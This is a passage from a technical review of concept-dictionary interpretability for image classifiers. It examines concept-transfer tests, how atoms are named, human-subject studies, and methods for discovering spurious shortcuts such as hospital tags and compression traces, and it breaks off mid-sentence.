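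Vanian and colleagues' study of the deepfake detector transfers concepts from one image to another instead of deleting them. The test has three steps:

1. Split each image's activation into a neutral base, at which every concept sits exactly at its detection threshold, and a set of codes for how far each concept departs from that threshold.
2. Combine the base of one image with the codes of another.
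3. Run the combination through the rest of the detector and check whether the output matches the prediction for the image that supplied the codes.

It matched in 87.34 percent of cases. Vanian and colleagues also steered wrong predictions to the right answer, and they consider the two results together strong evidence that the output depends mainly on the concepts. Transferring codes is less likely than deleting them to produce impossible values, because the transferred codes come from a real image. The combination can still be unusual, because there may be no real image with both that base and those codes.

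The number is hard to interpret without a baseline. About 78 percent of the test images are fake, so if the pairs had the same mix, a detector that always answered "fake" would match about 78 percent of the time. With a balanced mix, it would match half the time. Vanian and colleagues don't report how often random directions would achieve the same result, and random directions might do well. About 25 dimensions account for over 90 percent of the variation in this layer, so transferring 16 concepts could move a large part of the activation.

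The extraction method also makes the test easier to pass. It includes a training term, introduced by Doumanoglou and colleagues, that aligns the points where the concept detectors' outputs are uncertain with the points where the network's predictions are uncertain. The neutral base is such a point, so the network's prediction should be uncertain there by design, and whatever codes are added will tend to determine it. Vanian and colleagues also used the transfer accuracy to help choose the number of concepts. The result still has some value, because the training could have failed if the directions had no influence on the output. It would be more convincing if the test counted only pairs with different predictions and were repeated with random directions that move the activation equally far.

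### Why more than one dictionary can pass

Even well-controlled tests may not single out one dictionary, because many of them check a dictionary only against its own predictions. The two dictionaries for the dog photograph explain it equally well but assign different importance to grass. Deleting (0, 1) from one lowers the dog score by 1.6, and deleting fur from the other lowers it by 2.2, as each dictionary predicts. Both have a SURF error of zero if the importances come from the class weights.

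Transferring codes doesn't help, because moving all the codes from one photograph to another moves the same part of the activation whichever pair of atoms the engineer uses. Similarly, another 16 concepts that spanned the same space in the deepfake detector, with thresholds set to match, would give the same 87.34 percent. The test supports a claim about the whole set of concepts but provides little evidence about "fake mouth" or "real nose" separately.

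Editing the photograph can distinguish between the two accounts. If grass and fur are the network's own features, replacing the lawn with a bare floor removes one unit of (1, 0) and lowers the dog score by 0.5. The first dictionary, with grass and fur, predicts this drop, while the one with (1, 0) and (0, 1) predicts a drop of 1.1. The test is valid only if the edit leaves the dog unchanged and "grass" is the correct name for the atom.

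## Whether people read the concepts correctly

Even if deleting an atom lowers the classifier's pneumonia score, the engineer still has to work out what the atom stands for. If she wrongly labels it "hospital tag", she will look for the fault in the wrong place, however good the dictionary is.

### How an atom gets its name

Researchers usually interpret an atom by ranking the images or patches in the probe set by the atom's code, displaying the top 9 to 25, and asking a person or a language model what they have in common. The atom may also be active in thousands of other images that nobody looks at.

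*Representational Difference Explanations* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025) uses a thought experiment to show how an atom's top images can mislead. In a set of drawings that change gradually from squares to circles, an atom that responds to roundness has its highest code for circles and a lower code for squares with rounded corners. The top images are therefore all circles, and anyone who sees them will conclude that the atom responds only to circles.

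The weaker responses can add up to more than the strong ones. If the set has 50 circles with a code of 1 and 150 other rounded shapes with a code of 0.5, the other shapes account for 75 of the 125 units of activity. At the last layer, where each unit of an atom's activity has the same effect on a class score, 60 percent of the atom's contribution over the whole set would come from shapes that the name "circle" doesn't cover.

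Kondapaneni and colleagues also found a real case in which someone who looked only at the top images would have missed a difference between two versions of a network. They trained a small network to recognise handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s, and compared a version that was 94 percent accurate with a later one that was 98 percent accurate. Non-negative factorisation produced almost the same top images for both. One atom in each version had only 5s among its top images but also responded weakly to 3s and 8s, and these weak responses differed between the versions.

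Their own method defines a concept as a group of images that one network represents as similar and the other doesn't, instead of relying on top images. The examples are the whole concept, so they can't misrepresent it. They acknowledge the drawback that a graded property such as roundness has to be split into several concepts.

### Too narrow, too broad, or the wrong cue

The name "circle" is too narrow for the roundness atom, and "shape" would be too broad. A name can also refer to something that only accompanies the real cue, as when an atom called "hospital tag" responds to the grain of a portable scanner. This seems to be true of the atom that Klotz and colleagues matched to "sports ball", which responded to a tennis scene with no visible ball.

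If a concept's name is too narrow, the engineer underestimates how many images the fault affects. If it is too broad, she may think the classifier relies on things it doesn't use. Naming the wrong cue is probably the most dangerous error, because it can lead her to miss the fault entirely. If she pastes the tag into X-rays of healthy lungs and the diagnosis doesn't change, she may conclude that the classifier is sound when it actually relies on the scanner.

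### How the probe set changes the name

The top images come only from the probe set, so a different set may lead to a different name for the same atom. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues measured this effect in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), using a network that recognises 365 kinds of scene. They named 123 of its neurons twice, once with each of two collections of labelled photographs, ADE20k and Pascal. An automatic method chose the label whose outlined regions best overlapped the regions where the neuron was active.

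Of the 123 neurons, 60 got very different names from the two collections. One was named "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. The neuron might respond to both, but Ramaswamy and colleagues found that in such cases the name from one collection usually scored below the method's cut-off in the other. Both names also fit the neuron poorly, with an overlap of 0.069 for "pool table" and 0.171 for "horse", where 1 would be a perfect match.

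Concepts that people define in advance have the same problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues computed two CAVs for each of 32 concepts, one from Pascal images and one from ADE20k images. The CAVs detected their concepts fairly well, but the two CAVs for the same concept were almost perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1. A likely reason is that the collections contain different things. For instance, dogs appear in 12 percent of the Pascal images but only 0.5 percent of the ADE20k images.

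These experiments used neurons and labelled concepts, not extracted atoms. The effect could be larger for a dictionary, because a dictionary's probe set determines both its atoms and the pictures people use to name them.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a probe set that resembles the classifier's training data. Such a set is sensible for learning what the classifier usually responds to, but it also preserves the coincidences that cause naming errors. To tell whether a concept is the tag or the scanner grain, the engineer also needs images from outside the training distribution, such as tagged X-rays from a different scanner.

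### Coherent pictures and confident readers

Many studies ask people whether an atom's top images belong together. In *CFM*, Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues (2026) showed about 1,000 SAE atoms to five raters each, who found more than half of the atoms mostly or completely consistent. Consistency matters because nobody can name an atom whose top images look random. But people can still misread a consistent atom. They would rate the roundness atom as completely consistent, for example, and still call it "circle".

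A harder test is to ask people about images they haven't seen. Earlier studies showed participants examples of images that activated a neuron strongly or weakly, then asked which of two new images would activate it strongly. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found a flaw in this design when they replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which carry little information about the neuron. Participants should have been right half the time, but for one network they were right 60 percent of the time, apparently because they could use the weakly activating examples to rule out the wrong answer.

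Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests without answer choices and used them to compare SAE atoms from six vision transformers. Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated an atom, heatmaps of where it was active, and an artificial image designed to activate it. They then either clicked where they expected the atom to be active in a new photograph, or described the atom in a few words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

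| Model | Location score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, trained on labelled images | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, a smaller version | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2's atoms, yet they were worst at locating those atoms and agreed least about what they were. The differences in confidence are small, but higher confidence clearly didn't mean better understanding. This matters because much dictionary research uses DINOv2, and researchers often support their claims with galleries of its atoms.

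The four models at the bottom of the table are foundation models, which learn from very large general collections of images. All four scored below ViT-B, a model of the same size. How well a model classified or segmented images didn't predict how well people understood its atoms. The best predictor was how concentrated an atom's activity was within the image. This correlated at 0.91 with the location score, though across only six models. If this holds more widely, people should find it easier to understand an atom for a small hospital tag than one for scanner grain, which covers the whole picture.

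The descriptions are a weaker test than the clicks. Colin and colleagues scored them by how well they matched the nine photographs participants had just seen and how well participants agreed with each other. For the roundness atom, everyone would write "circle", which would match all nine photographs. The location test uses new photographs, but participants only have to identify where the atom is active, not whether it is active at all.

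### Predicting what the classifier will do

Engineers most need to know whether an explanation helps people predict the classifier's output. Colin, Fel and two co-authors published the standard test for this in 2022. Participants study images with explanations and the classifier's decisions, then predict its decisions on new images without explanations. If they do better than people who saw no explanations, they have learned something about the classifier from the explanations.

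Fel (2024) reports in *Sparks of Explainability* that heatmaps were enough to reveal biases to users in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. CRAFT was meant to do better, and Fel, Picard and colleagues reported a significant improvement in two of three tasks in their own study of it.

A later study, *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), did not reproduce this benefit. It compared its method with ACE, CRAFT, a simple type of heatmap and no explanation. Of the 531 people recruited, 465 passed the screening, and each person did one task with one type of explanation. The three rounds used 5, 10 and 15 training images, and each ended with a test on seven images. The table shows average test accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without explanations.

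| Explanation | Husky or wolf (finding a bias) | Otter or beaver (finding a subtle cue) | Kit fox or red fox (understanding errors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Simple heatmap | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| ACE | 1.01 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| CRAFT | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| VisionLogic | 1.25 | 1.10 | 0.98 |

The clearest result is for the bias task, which 161 people did, 30 of them with VisionLogic. By the last round, the VisionLogic group correctly predicted 91 percent of the classifier's decisions, compared with 70 percent for the group without explanations. VisionLogic was significantly better than every alternative on this task. On the otter task, it was significantly better than ACE and CRAFT but not significantly better than no explanation. There were no significant differences on the fox task.

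VisionLogic explains individual neurons in the last layer. It picks the few whose contributions are enough to reproduce the prediction, then for each one searches for a region of the image that switches the neuron off when blurred. Because this isn't a concept dictionary in the sense used here, VisionLogic's success is only weak evidence about dictionaries. The two methods in the study that do extract dictionaries, ACE and CRAFT, gave no significant advantage over showing people nothing, but most groups had 25 to 45 people, which may have been too few to detect a modest benefit.

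It is unclear why CRAFT did so much worse here than in its own study. Geng and colleagues displayed every method's concepts as boxes, which may have put CRAFT at a disadvantage, and they had to replace one of the original tasks because its images were no longer available. They also point out that the earlier analysis did not check whether the data met the assumptions of its statistical tests. Many scores in their own data were close to 100 percent, which violated those assumptions, so they used tests that don't require them. Each study was run by the inventors of the method that did best in it, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

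A misleading explanation could also be worse than none. Several groups in the table did worse than the group without explanations, but none of these differences was statistically significant. There is better evidence that explanations can make people agree with a model more without making them more accurate. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) studied 12 dermatology doctors and trainees diagnosing skin conditions and 104 other people playing blackjack, all with help from models that predict named concepts and then use them to predict the answer. Participants agreed with the models more when they could see the concepts, but their accuracy did not rise significantly, and some of their trust was misplaced.

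Even when concepts are named correctly, people may fail to spot them in an image. Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 125 participants a list of named concepts and asked which were present in each photograph. Participants recognised 72 percent of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts, and 57 percent when it had 32. The researchers then used these answers to calculate which of four classes the explanation would predict. They had chosen photographs for which correct answers would always lead to the classifier's prediction, but participants' answers did so only about 64 percent of the time, regardless of the length of the list. People who had seen only example images for each class matched the classifier's prediction in 60 percent of cases and took less time.

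### Names from a language model

Naming thousands of atoms by hand is impractical, so researchers have started to automate it. Wittenmayer and colleagues use CLIP, which represents images and text in the same space. For each atom, they search a large vocabulary for the word whose vector is closest to the atom's in direction. For a specific atom, such as one for a turtle's shell, they first add the directions of the more general atoms that are always active when that atom is active.

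To check the automatic names, people labeled atoms from their top images. The automatic names were much closer to these labels than randomly drawn names were. This is a weak test, because even "dog" would be much closer than a random word to a person's label for an atom that responds only to wet fur. The people also saw only the top images, so they might have made the same mistakes as in the roundness example.

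Akash, Bhusal and colleagues (2026), in *Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On*, reverse the usual order and choose the names before extracting the atoms. Their method, LAD, also works on ordinary classifiers that have no connection to text:

1. A language model proposes 25 short visual descriptions for a class, such as "pointy ears" and "whiskers" for "cat".
2. CLIP scores how well each description fits each part of each image. To direct it to one part, the method draws a small red circle there.
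3. The method uses these scores as the codes Z and keeps them fixed. It then finds the non-negative atoms D that best reconstruct the classifier's activations.
4. For a new image, it solves only for the codes, as CRAFT does.

The names can be wrong even though they are part of the extraction here. Suppose the list for "dog" includes "fur" but not "grass", and every dog in the probe set stands on a lawn, with half as much grass as fur. For the photograph with the activation (2.2, 1.6), CLIP correctly gives fur a score of 2. The atom that fits best is then (1.1, 0.8), because twice that is (2.2, 1.6). This "fur" atom includes half a unit of grass, so the explanation attributes the whole dog score of 2.7 to fur. In general, if the real cue is missing from the list, the explanation attributes its effect to whichever named concept usually accompanies it. For example, a language model asked for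 visual signs of pneumonia might well omit a hospital tag.

Akash and colleagues support their method, LAD, with a deletion test in which higher scores are better. LAD scored 0.902 on everyday photographs, against 0.507 for a version that learned the codes instead of taking them from CLIP. Taking the codes from CLIP therefore helps to find directions that matter to the classifier. But the test doesn't check whether the names are right, since swapping the labels "pointy ears" and "whiskers" afterwards would leave every deletion score unchanged. Repeating the extraction with descriptions of something unrelated would be more informative. If the deletion score stayed high, the meaning of the words could not be the reason.

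### Testing a name

A name is a prediction about when the atom will be active, so an engineer can test the name on images that weren't used to choose it. Suppose she has 1,000 new drawings, with 50 of circles, 150 of other round shapes and 800 of angular shapes. The roundness atom is active in 200 of them. All the round shapes happen to be red, and none of the angular ones are.

| Name | Drawings that fit the name and activate the atom | Active drawings that fit the name |
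|---|---|---|
| Circle | 50 of 50 | 50 of 200 |
| Shape | 200 of 1,000 | 200 of 200 |
| Round shape | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |
| Red shape | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 |

The last column shows that "circle" is too narrow, and the middle column shows that "shape" is too broad. But if she tested only the 50 drawings with the highest codes, "circle" would look perfect. The sample therefore has to include both images where the atom is weakly active and images where it is inactive. The people who judge whether an image fits the name should not know how active the atom is, since they might otherwise interpret the name too loosely to make it fit.

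A test with equal numbers of active and inactive images can make a rare atom's name look more accurate than it would be in practice. Suppose an atom is active in one X-ray out of a thousand, and its name fits all of those X-rays and 1 percent of the others. In a test with 100 active and 100 inactive X-rays, the name would be wrong for only one of them. In a hospital archive of 100,000 X-rays, it would fit the 100 active ones and 999 others, so only 9 percent of the X-rays that fit the name would activate the atom.

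Testing the name "red shape" requires near misses, such as red squares and blue circles. More images of the same kind can't show that the name is wrong, because redness and roundness always occur together in this set. For the hospital tag, the engineer could use X-rays with a different label in the same corner, tagged X-rays with the tag digitally removed, and untagged X-rays from the portable scanner. If the atom stays active after the tag is removed, the name is wrong or at least incomplete.

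Blurring part of an image is a quicker check, but it can be too easy to pass. In Geng and colleagues' tests on a ResNet-50, the search found a region that switched the neuron off when blurred in 90 percent of cases, but that region typically covered 46 percent of the picture. A similar search with randomly placed boxes succeeded in 81 percent of cases. Finding such a region is therefore weak evidence that the neuron responds to the object inside it.

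Another useful check is whether the named thing is easy to detect from a network's activations. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained linear classifiers to do this and found that many concepts were harder to detect than the classes they were supposed to explain. On a scale from 0 to 100, "bathroom" scored 43.3, while "shower" scored 18.8 and "screen door" 9.6. They doubt that a network recognises bathrooms by detecting screen doors if it represents screen doors so poorly. A low score doesn't refute a name, because a network could combine many weak signals, but it is a good reason to look for a simpler cue that accompanies the named thing.

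## Whether a dictionary reveals a fault nobody suspected

An engineer who suspects the hospital tag can confirm the fault with one good test, because she knows which X-rays to edit and what result to expect. Concept dictionaries should also help an engineer who has never noticed the tag, but this is much harder because she has to search for the fault. Her search can fail if the probe set contains no tagged X-rays or if the extraction doesn't give the tag an atom. Even if the atom exists, she may never look at it among thousands of others, or she may look at it and think it harmless.

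How much an experiment shows about a method's ability to discover faults depends on where the fault came from. Researchers who plant a fault know the right answer, so they can count how often the method finds it and how often it raises a false alarm on a sound model. Rediscovering a fault that other people have described is weaker evidence, because the researchers already know what to look for in the pictures. Engineers most want to find new faults, but a list of them doesn't show how many the method missed. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) also remark in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* that interpretability tools have identified previously unknown bugs in comparatively few cases.

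### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, designed an experiment for this situation. They imagined an engineer who receives a network for detecting knee arthritis and doesn't know that it relies on a hospital tag. To recreate her problem, they trained networks on hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. In each case they added a spurious signal (a text tag, vertical stripes, or a blurred background) to the training images of one class.

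A network may ignore a signal that its training data contains, so Adebayo and colleagues checked each one with a "spurious score":

1. Take images that lack the signal and that the network does not assign to the class linked with it.
2. Add the signal to these images.
3. Count the share that the network now assigns to that class.

If adding the tag to 200 X-rays of older children moves 180 of them into the "pre-puberty" class, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network faulty if its score for a signal was above 0.85, and normal if its scores for all three signals were below 0.1 in every class. These thresholds leave out networks that rely moderately on a signal, so the experiment covers severe faults, which should be the easiest to find.

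They then compared explanations in three ways:

| Measure | Explanations compared | Result that would help the engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Known-signal detection | The faulty network's explanation of images with the signal, and an ideal one that points only to the signal | They are similar |
| Cause for concern | The faulty and normal networks' explanations of images without the signal | They differ, so she notices that something is wrong |
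| False alarm | The faulty and normal networks' explanations of images with the signal | They differ, so she doesn't accuse a sound network |

Heatmaps did fairly well when the signal was a tag and the images contained it. On the hand X-rays, the four heatmap methods scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for known-signal detection, where 1 is a perfect match. But heatmaps of normal networks also highlighted the tag, so an engineer might reject a network that doesn't use it. For the blur, the known-signal scores were only 0.13 to 0.21.

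For TCAV, the concepts were the spurious signals and parts of the hand that a radiologist inspects, such as the wrist and the finger joints. When Adebayo and colleagues tested for a spurious signal by name, TCAV revealed the networks' reliance on the tag and the stripes but not on the blur. With only the anatomical concepts, they found no significant difference between faulty and normal networks, though a test on so few concepts could have missed a real one. They also conclude that TCAV is less prone to false alarms than heatmaps. The evidence for this is unclear, because their table reports no significant difference between faulty and normal networks on the false-alarm measure, which by their own definition would count against that conclusion.

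### What 200 people concluded

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to judge a classifier of dog breeds. Participants saw its predictions with a heatmap, TCAV scores, a list of the most influential training images, or no explanation. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One group knew in advance about possible spurious signals and the other did not. The table gives the median ratings.

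| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Normal model, told | Faulty model, not told | Faulty model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Participants who had not been told of the signals did not conclusively reject the faulty model with any method. Among those who had been told, only the TCAV group rejected it, with a median rating of 2, compared with 4 for people who saw no explanation.

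The explanations did have some effect on the people who weren't told. With heatmaps or TCAV, their median rating for the faulty model was 3 instead of 4, while their median for the normal model stayed at 4, so they may have sensed that something was wrong. But 3 is the middle of the scale and would probably not stop anyone from releasing the model.

### Letting the algorithm propose the concept

The main reply to this study is the usual argument for extraction, that nobody has to name the tag first, as they do with TCAV. Adebayo and colleagues accept that extraction is a promising direction, but no participant in their study read an extracted dictionary.

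They did try ACE's segmentation step. It isolated the tag in only 25 percent of the images they tested, and it didn't work for the stripes or the blur. They take this as a sign that ACE might miss hidden signals, which seems too pessimistic for the tag. With 200 tagged X-rays, a quarter would still supply about 50 segments that show the tag, which could be enough to form a cluster. Blur is a bigger problem for ACE because there is no outline to segment. SAEs don't segment images, so this result doesn't apply to them.

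The study therefore does not test whether a dictionary extracted from a faulty network contains an atom for the signal, whether people who don't expect the signal would recognise the atom as a fault, or how often they would see faults in a network that has none.

Extraction also can't help when the engineer has no images with the signal, which is the situation behind the cause-for-concern measure. Casper and colleagues point out that a tool that uses a dataset to interpret a network can describe only the network's behaviour on features in that dataset.

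### Searching a dictionary for biases

The most direct evidence for the reply comes from Choi and Lim (2025), in *ConceptScope*. They trained an SAE with 32,768 atoms on CLIP's activations for ImageNet, a collection of about 1.28 million labelled photographs. A filter removed atoms that were rarely strong or almost always active, and a language model named the remaining 3,103. For each class, the method then sorts the most active atoms into three groups:

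- *Target concepts* are needed to recognise the class, such as a turtle's shell. Hiding the region where the atom is active weakens CLIP's match between the image and the class name, and showing only that region preserves the match.
- *Context concepts* are all the others, such as a beach.
- *Bias concepts* are context concepts that are unusually strong in the class, at least one standard deviation above the average context concept.

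Choi and Lim tested ConceptScope on biases that earlier researchers had planted or already knew about. In the Waterbirds dataset, 95 percent of the waterbirds in the training images appear in front of water. In CelebA, about 93 percent of the blond people are women. NICO++ ties each of six classes to a background, such as mammals to rocks. ConceptScope retrieved the ten test images in which a bias atom was strongest, and its score was the share of those images that showed the bias. It scored 100 percent on Waterbirds and CelebA and 73 to 74 percent on NICO++, where the best rival scored 60 to 67 percent.

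This score is high only if the method flags a suitable atom, so it is some evidence of discovery, but it doesn't account for wrong atoms the method also flags. On datasets without known biases, ConceptScope reported an average of 2.45 bias concepts per class. Some appear to be new, such as the link between necklaces and mannequins or between ice rinks and New York City. Choi and Lim support these with example images but give no false-alarm rate. The rate could be high because the threshold depends on the other concepts in the class, so even a class with no harmful bias is likely to have a concept above the threshold.

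A bias in the dataset may also not affect the classifier. ConceptScope uses CLIP to describe the photographs and never examines the classifier that an engineer wants to debug. It can show that about 75 percent of ImageNet's leatherback turtles are on beaches, but not whether a particular classifier relies on the sand. Choi and Lim found that 34 ImageNet classifiers were more accurate on images where both the target and bias concepts were strong than on images where only the target was. This is indirect evidence that the classifiers use the context, although photographs with an unusual background may also be harder for other reasons.

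ConceptScope would probably miss a hospital tag, because it averages each atom's code over 257 positions and drops every atom whose average doesn't exceed 0.5 in any image. An atom active at only two positions would need a code of about 64 at each to be kept. This weakness doesn't show up on the benchmarks, because most of their biases are backgrounds that fill much of the picture.

### Testing thousands of words

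A method can also keep TCAV's named concepts but test so many that nobody has to suspect the right one. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (Janizek, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests models that answer written questions about images, such as whether a skin lesion is malignant. It starts with the 20,000 most common English words and adds medical terms. A model similar to CLIP scores how well each word fits each image. For each word, a linear regression then finds the direction in the tested model's activations that best predicts those scores, and the method measures how the model's output changes along that direction.

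Janizek and colleagues first planted faults by training models on simple drawings in which a colour or shape went with a particular answer. They reversed that link in the probe set to mislead any method that looked only for correlations. Their method gave the correct direction of the planted feature's effect in 92 percent of 60 models, compared with 18 percent for a purely correlational method. They excluded position features, such as left or right, because their method had failed on them in an earlier test.

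On photographs of skin, the words that most raised the predicted risk of cancer included "tattoo" and "purpura/petechiae", which are spots of bleeding under the skin. The matching images showed purple ink, which dermatologists use to mark a lesion for biopsy. Other researchers had already documented this shortcut. Janizek and colleagues newly found that its effect depended on the patient's skin tone and on whether the prompt included worked examples, and they confirmed the pattern by drawing purple dots on generated images of skin.

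They also found that one model gave lower cancer probabilities for lesions on the face, neck or scalp, and again confirmed this with generated images. These findings seem to be new, though they may not all be faults, since a doctor may also consider where a lesion is. For chest X-rays, the word "wiring" led them to pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads, which suggest that a doctor already thought the patient was ill. They based this last conclusion on the images that best matched the word.

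The method corrects strictly for the number of words it tests, but this protects less against false alarms than it seems to. The significance test draws repeated samples from the same images and checks whether the average score differs from zero, so almost any score will pass with enough repetitions. Janizek and colleagues don't report how many of the top words failed when they edited images, so the false-alarm rate on real models is unknown. They describe the method as a way to generate hypotheses.

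*CUBIC* (Méndez, Bontempo and colleagues, 2025) gives an idea of how much harder it is to find a bias without a list of suspected attributes. The researchers planted biases in simple classifiers built on CLIP by removing training images until an attribute, such as blond hair, correlated with the label. Their method then ranked concepts by how strongly they pushed the classifier towards each class. On photographs of faces, the strongest real bias was among the top five concepts 73 percent of the time when the method chose from a short list of attributes, and 37 percent of the time when it chose from about 160,000 phrases taken from image captions. The method returns five concepts for any classifier, biased or not, so these figures don't measure how often it raises false alarms.

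### A contest with secret faults

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes the nearest thing to a blind trial. The organisers planted four secret faults in an image classifier. Each made the classifier tend to give a particular wrong label when a certain everyday object was in the picture. For example, it often labelled photographs containing a spoon "lawn mower". Entrants knew the four wrong labels and had to name the objects that triggered them.

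Two of the five entries found all four objects, and the five together made 15 correct guesses out of 20. One of the two winners, TextCAVs, compared the faulty network with a clean one and ranked named concepts by how much more sensitive the faulty network was to them. The other trained an image generator to produce patches that caused the error.

This is good evidence that people can find faults they haven't seen, but the contest made the search much easier than it is in practice. Entrants knew that there were four faults, which classes they affected, and that the triggers were ordinary objects. TextCAVs also needed the clean network for comparison, something engineers rarely have. None of the entries extracted a concept dictionary, so the contest doesn't show whether a dictionary would have done as well.

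### An agent that tests its own guesses

An engineer may not need a dictionary to search for unknown faults. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built a system called SAIA, in which a language model investigates a vision model by experiment. It works in a loop:

1. SAIA proposes a cue, for example that a detector finds teddy bears more easily in classrooms.
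2. It generates or edits images to test the idea and records the detector's scores.
3. When it has settled on an explanation, it generates new images that should score high and others that should score low.
4. If the two groups don't differ enough, it revises the explanation and starts again, for up to ten rounds.

Li and colleagues tested SAIA on 130 models with planted faults of 18 types, including reliance on an object's colour, its background, or the age of the person using it. SAIA's explanations predicted the models' behaviour better after each round of revision. When the planted reliance was strong, a language model judge rated SAIA's explanations above those of simpler methods about 60 percent of the time, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

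Ten more models each had two planted cues. SAIA found both cues in four of the five models that needed both, but in only one of the five where either cue was enough. It probably stops searching once it has found one cue that works. If a classifier can diagnose pneumonia from either the tag or the scanner grain, an engineer might fix its reliance on the tag and never learn that it can also use the grain.

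SAIA has no measured false-alarm rate either, because every model in the benchmark had a planted fault. If none of its explanations passes after ten rounds, it returns the best one anyway, so it would presumably report a fault in a sound model too. On two widely used models, it reported cues that Li and colleagues describe as previously undocumented. CLIP recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and the object detector YOLOv8 relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians. This evidence is more direct than ConceptScope's, because SAIA changed the images and measured how these same models responded.

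SAIA can find a fault only if it first proposes the cue behind it, which is a weakness. It did worse on planted faults that contradict common associations, such as a detector that responds to aprons only when men wear them. A dictionary should have an advantage in such cases, because its atoms come from the network's activations and don't depend on what anyone finds plausible, but none of these studies compares the two approaches on the same faults. SAIA ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is far weaker than current language models, so its results probably understate what such an agent could do now.

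### Cues that are too rare

A dictionary can include a cue only if the probe set does. Suppose that a cue appears in a share p of all images and that an engineer picks n images at random. Each image lacks the cue with probability 1 − p, so the chance that the whole set lacks it is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If 0.1 percent of X-rays have the tag, the chance that a probe set of 1,000 contains none of them is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, the 37 percent mentioned earlier. A single tagged image is also unlikely to be enough for the dictionary to learn an atom for the tag. Klotz and colleagues' SAEs, for instance, seem to have had too few examples of some rare bird attributes to learn them. The last column of the table therefore shows how many images the engineer would need if an atom required ten examples, a number chosen only for illustration.

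| Frequency of the cue | Chance that 1,000 images contain none | Images needed for a 95% chance of at least one | Images needed for a 95% chance of at least ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | Less than 0.01% | 300 | 1,600 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 15,700 |
| 1 in 3,000 | 72% | 9,000 | 47,100 |

Rare cues can still have strong effects. In their 2023 benchmark, Casper and colleagues pasted small patches, such as a smiley face, into one in 3,000 training images and changed the labels. When they added these patches to new images, the network gave the planted label between 92 and 98 percent of the time.

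The engineer can improve her chances by sampling one class at a time. Suppose a tag appears in 0.1 percent of all X-rays, and all the tagged X-rays belong to a class that makes up 2 percent of the archive. The tag then appears in 5 percent of that class, so 1,000 images of the class would include about 50 tagged ones. This favors class-specific dictionaries such as those of ACE and CRAFT. But no sampling scheme helps if the cue first appears after the hospital has installed the classifier. Methods that generate images or test words have an advantage in that case, because they don't need an existing example.

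### Cues that people cannot see

Even a large probe set and a perfect extraction may not reveal a fault if the cue is invisible. Cameras and image software leave faint traces in the pixels, which depend on factors such as the lens, the exposure and the amount of JPEG compression. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos et al., 2026) shows that these traces can work as shortcuts because different subjects tend to be photographed in different ways. In a large collection of captioned web images, for example, pictures of football were taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

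To test the effect, the researchers assigned one of 22 compression settings to each ImageNet class and varied how often the images of a class received its setting. The stronger this link between compression and class was, the more compression interfered with the trained network's recognition of objects. A strong link reduced accuracy on the original test images but raised it on test images with the same link. A team whose test images come from the same source as its training images could therefore see good results and have no reason to look for a fault.

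Links that occur naturally in a dataset are much weaker than the strongest planted ones, but they seem to matter too. Stojnić and colleagues compared networks trained on two versions of ImageNet. Compression was more closely related to the class in the larger version, and networks trained on it were consistently more sensitive to these traces. Adebayo and colleagues cite a similar, earlier finding from medical imaging, in which a network for detecting hip fractures relied on the type of scanner.

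Suppose a dictionary contains an atom for a compression setting. A reader would dismiss it as noise if the images that activate it most strongly had nothing visible in common, or name it "football" if they all showed football. An engineer could catch such an atom by comparing its codes with the metadata in the image files, such as the scanner model or compression setting. She could also recompress a set of images and see which atoms' codes change. Neither check requires anyone to see the cue, but the first works only for properties that someone recorded, and the second only for properties she thinks to vary.

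### What an empty search shows

If an engineer searches a dictionary and finds nothing suspicious, how much reassurance that gives depends on how often the same search finds faults that exist. Among the studies here, only *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) reports both hits and false alarms for complete searches, and it concerns sound, not images. It planted five spurious sounds in training data, and the classifiers learned four of them as shortcuts. The method clearly identified three of the four. For the other, it reported a continuous sound without identifying it as wind. It raised no false alarms on models without shortcuts. These results are encouraging, but three out of four is compatible with a true hit rate anywhere from about 19 to 99 percent.

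Suppose that one classifier in five has a serious shortcut, and that the search never raises a false alarm. If h is the hit rate, the chance of a shortcut after an empty search is

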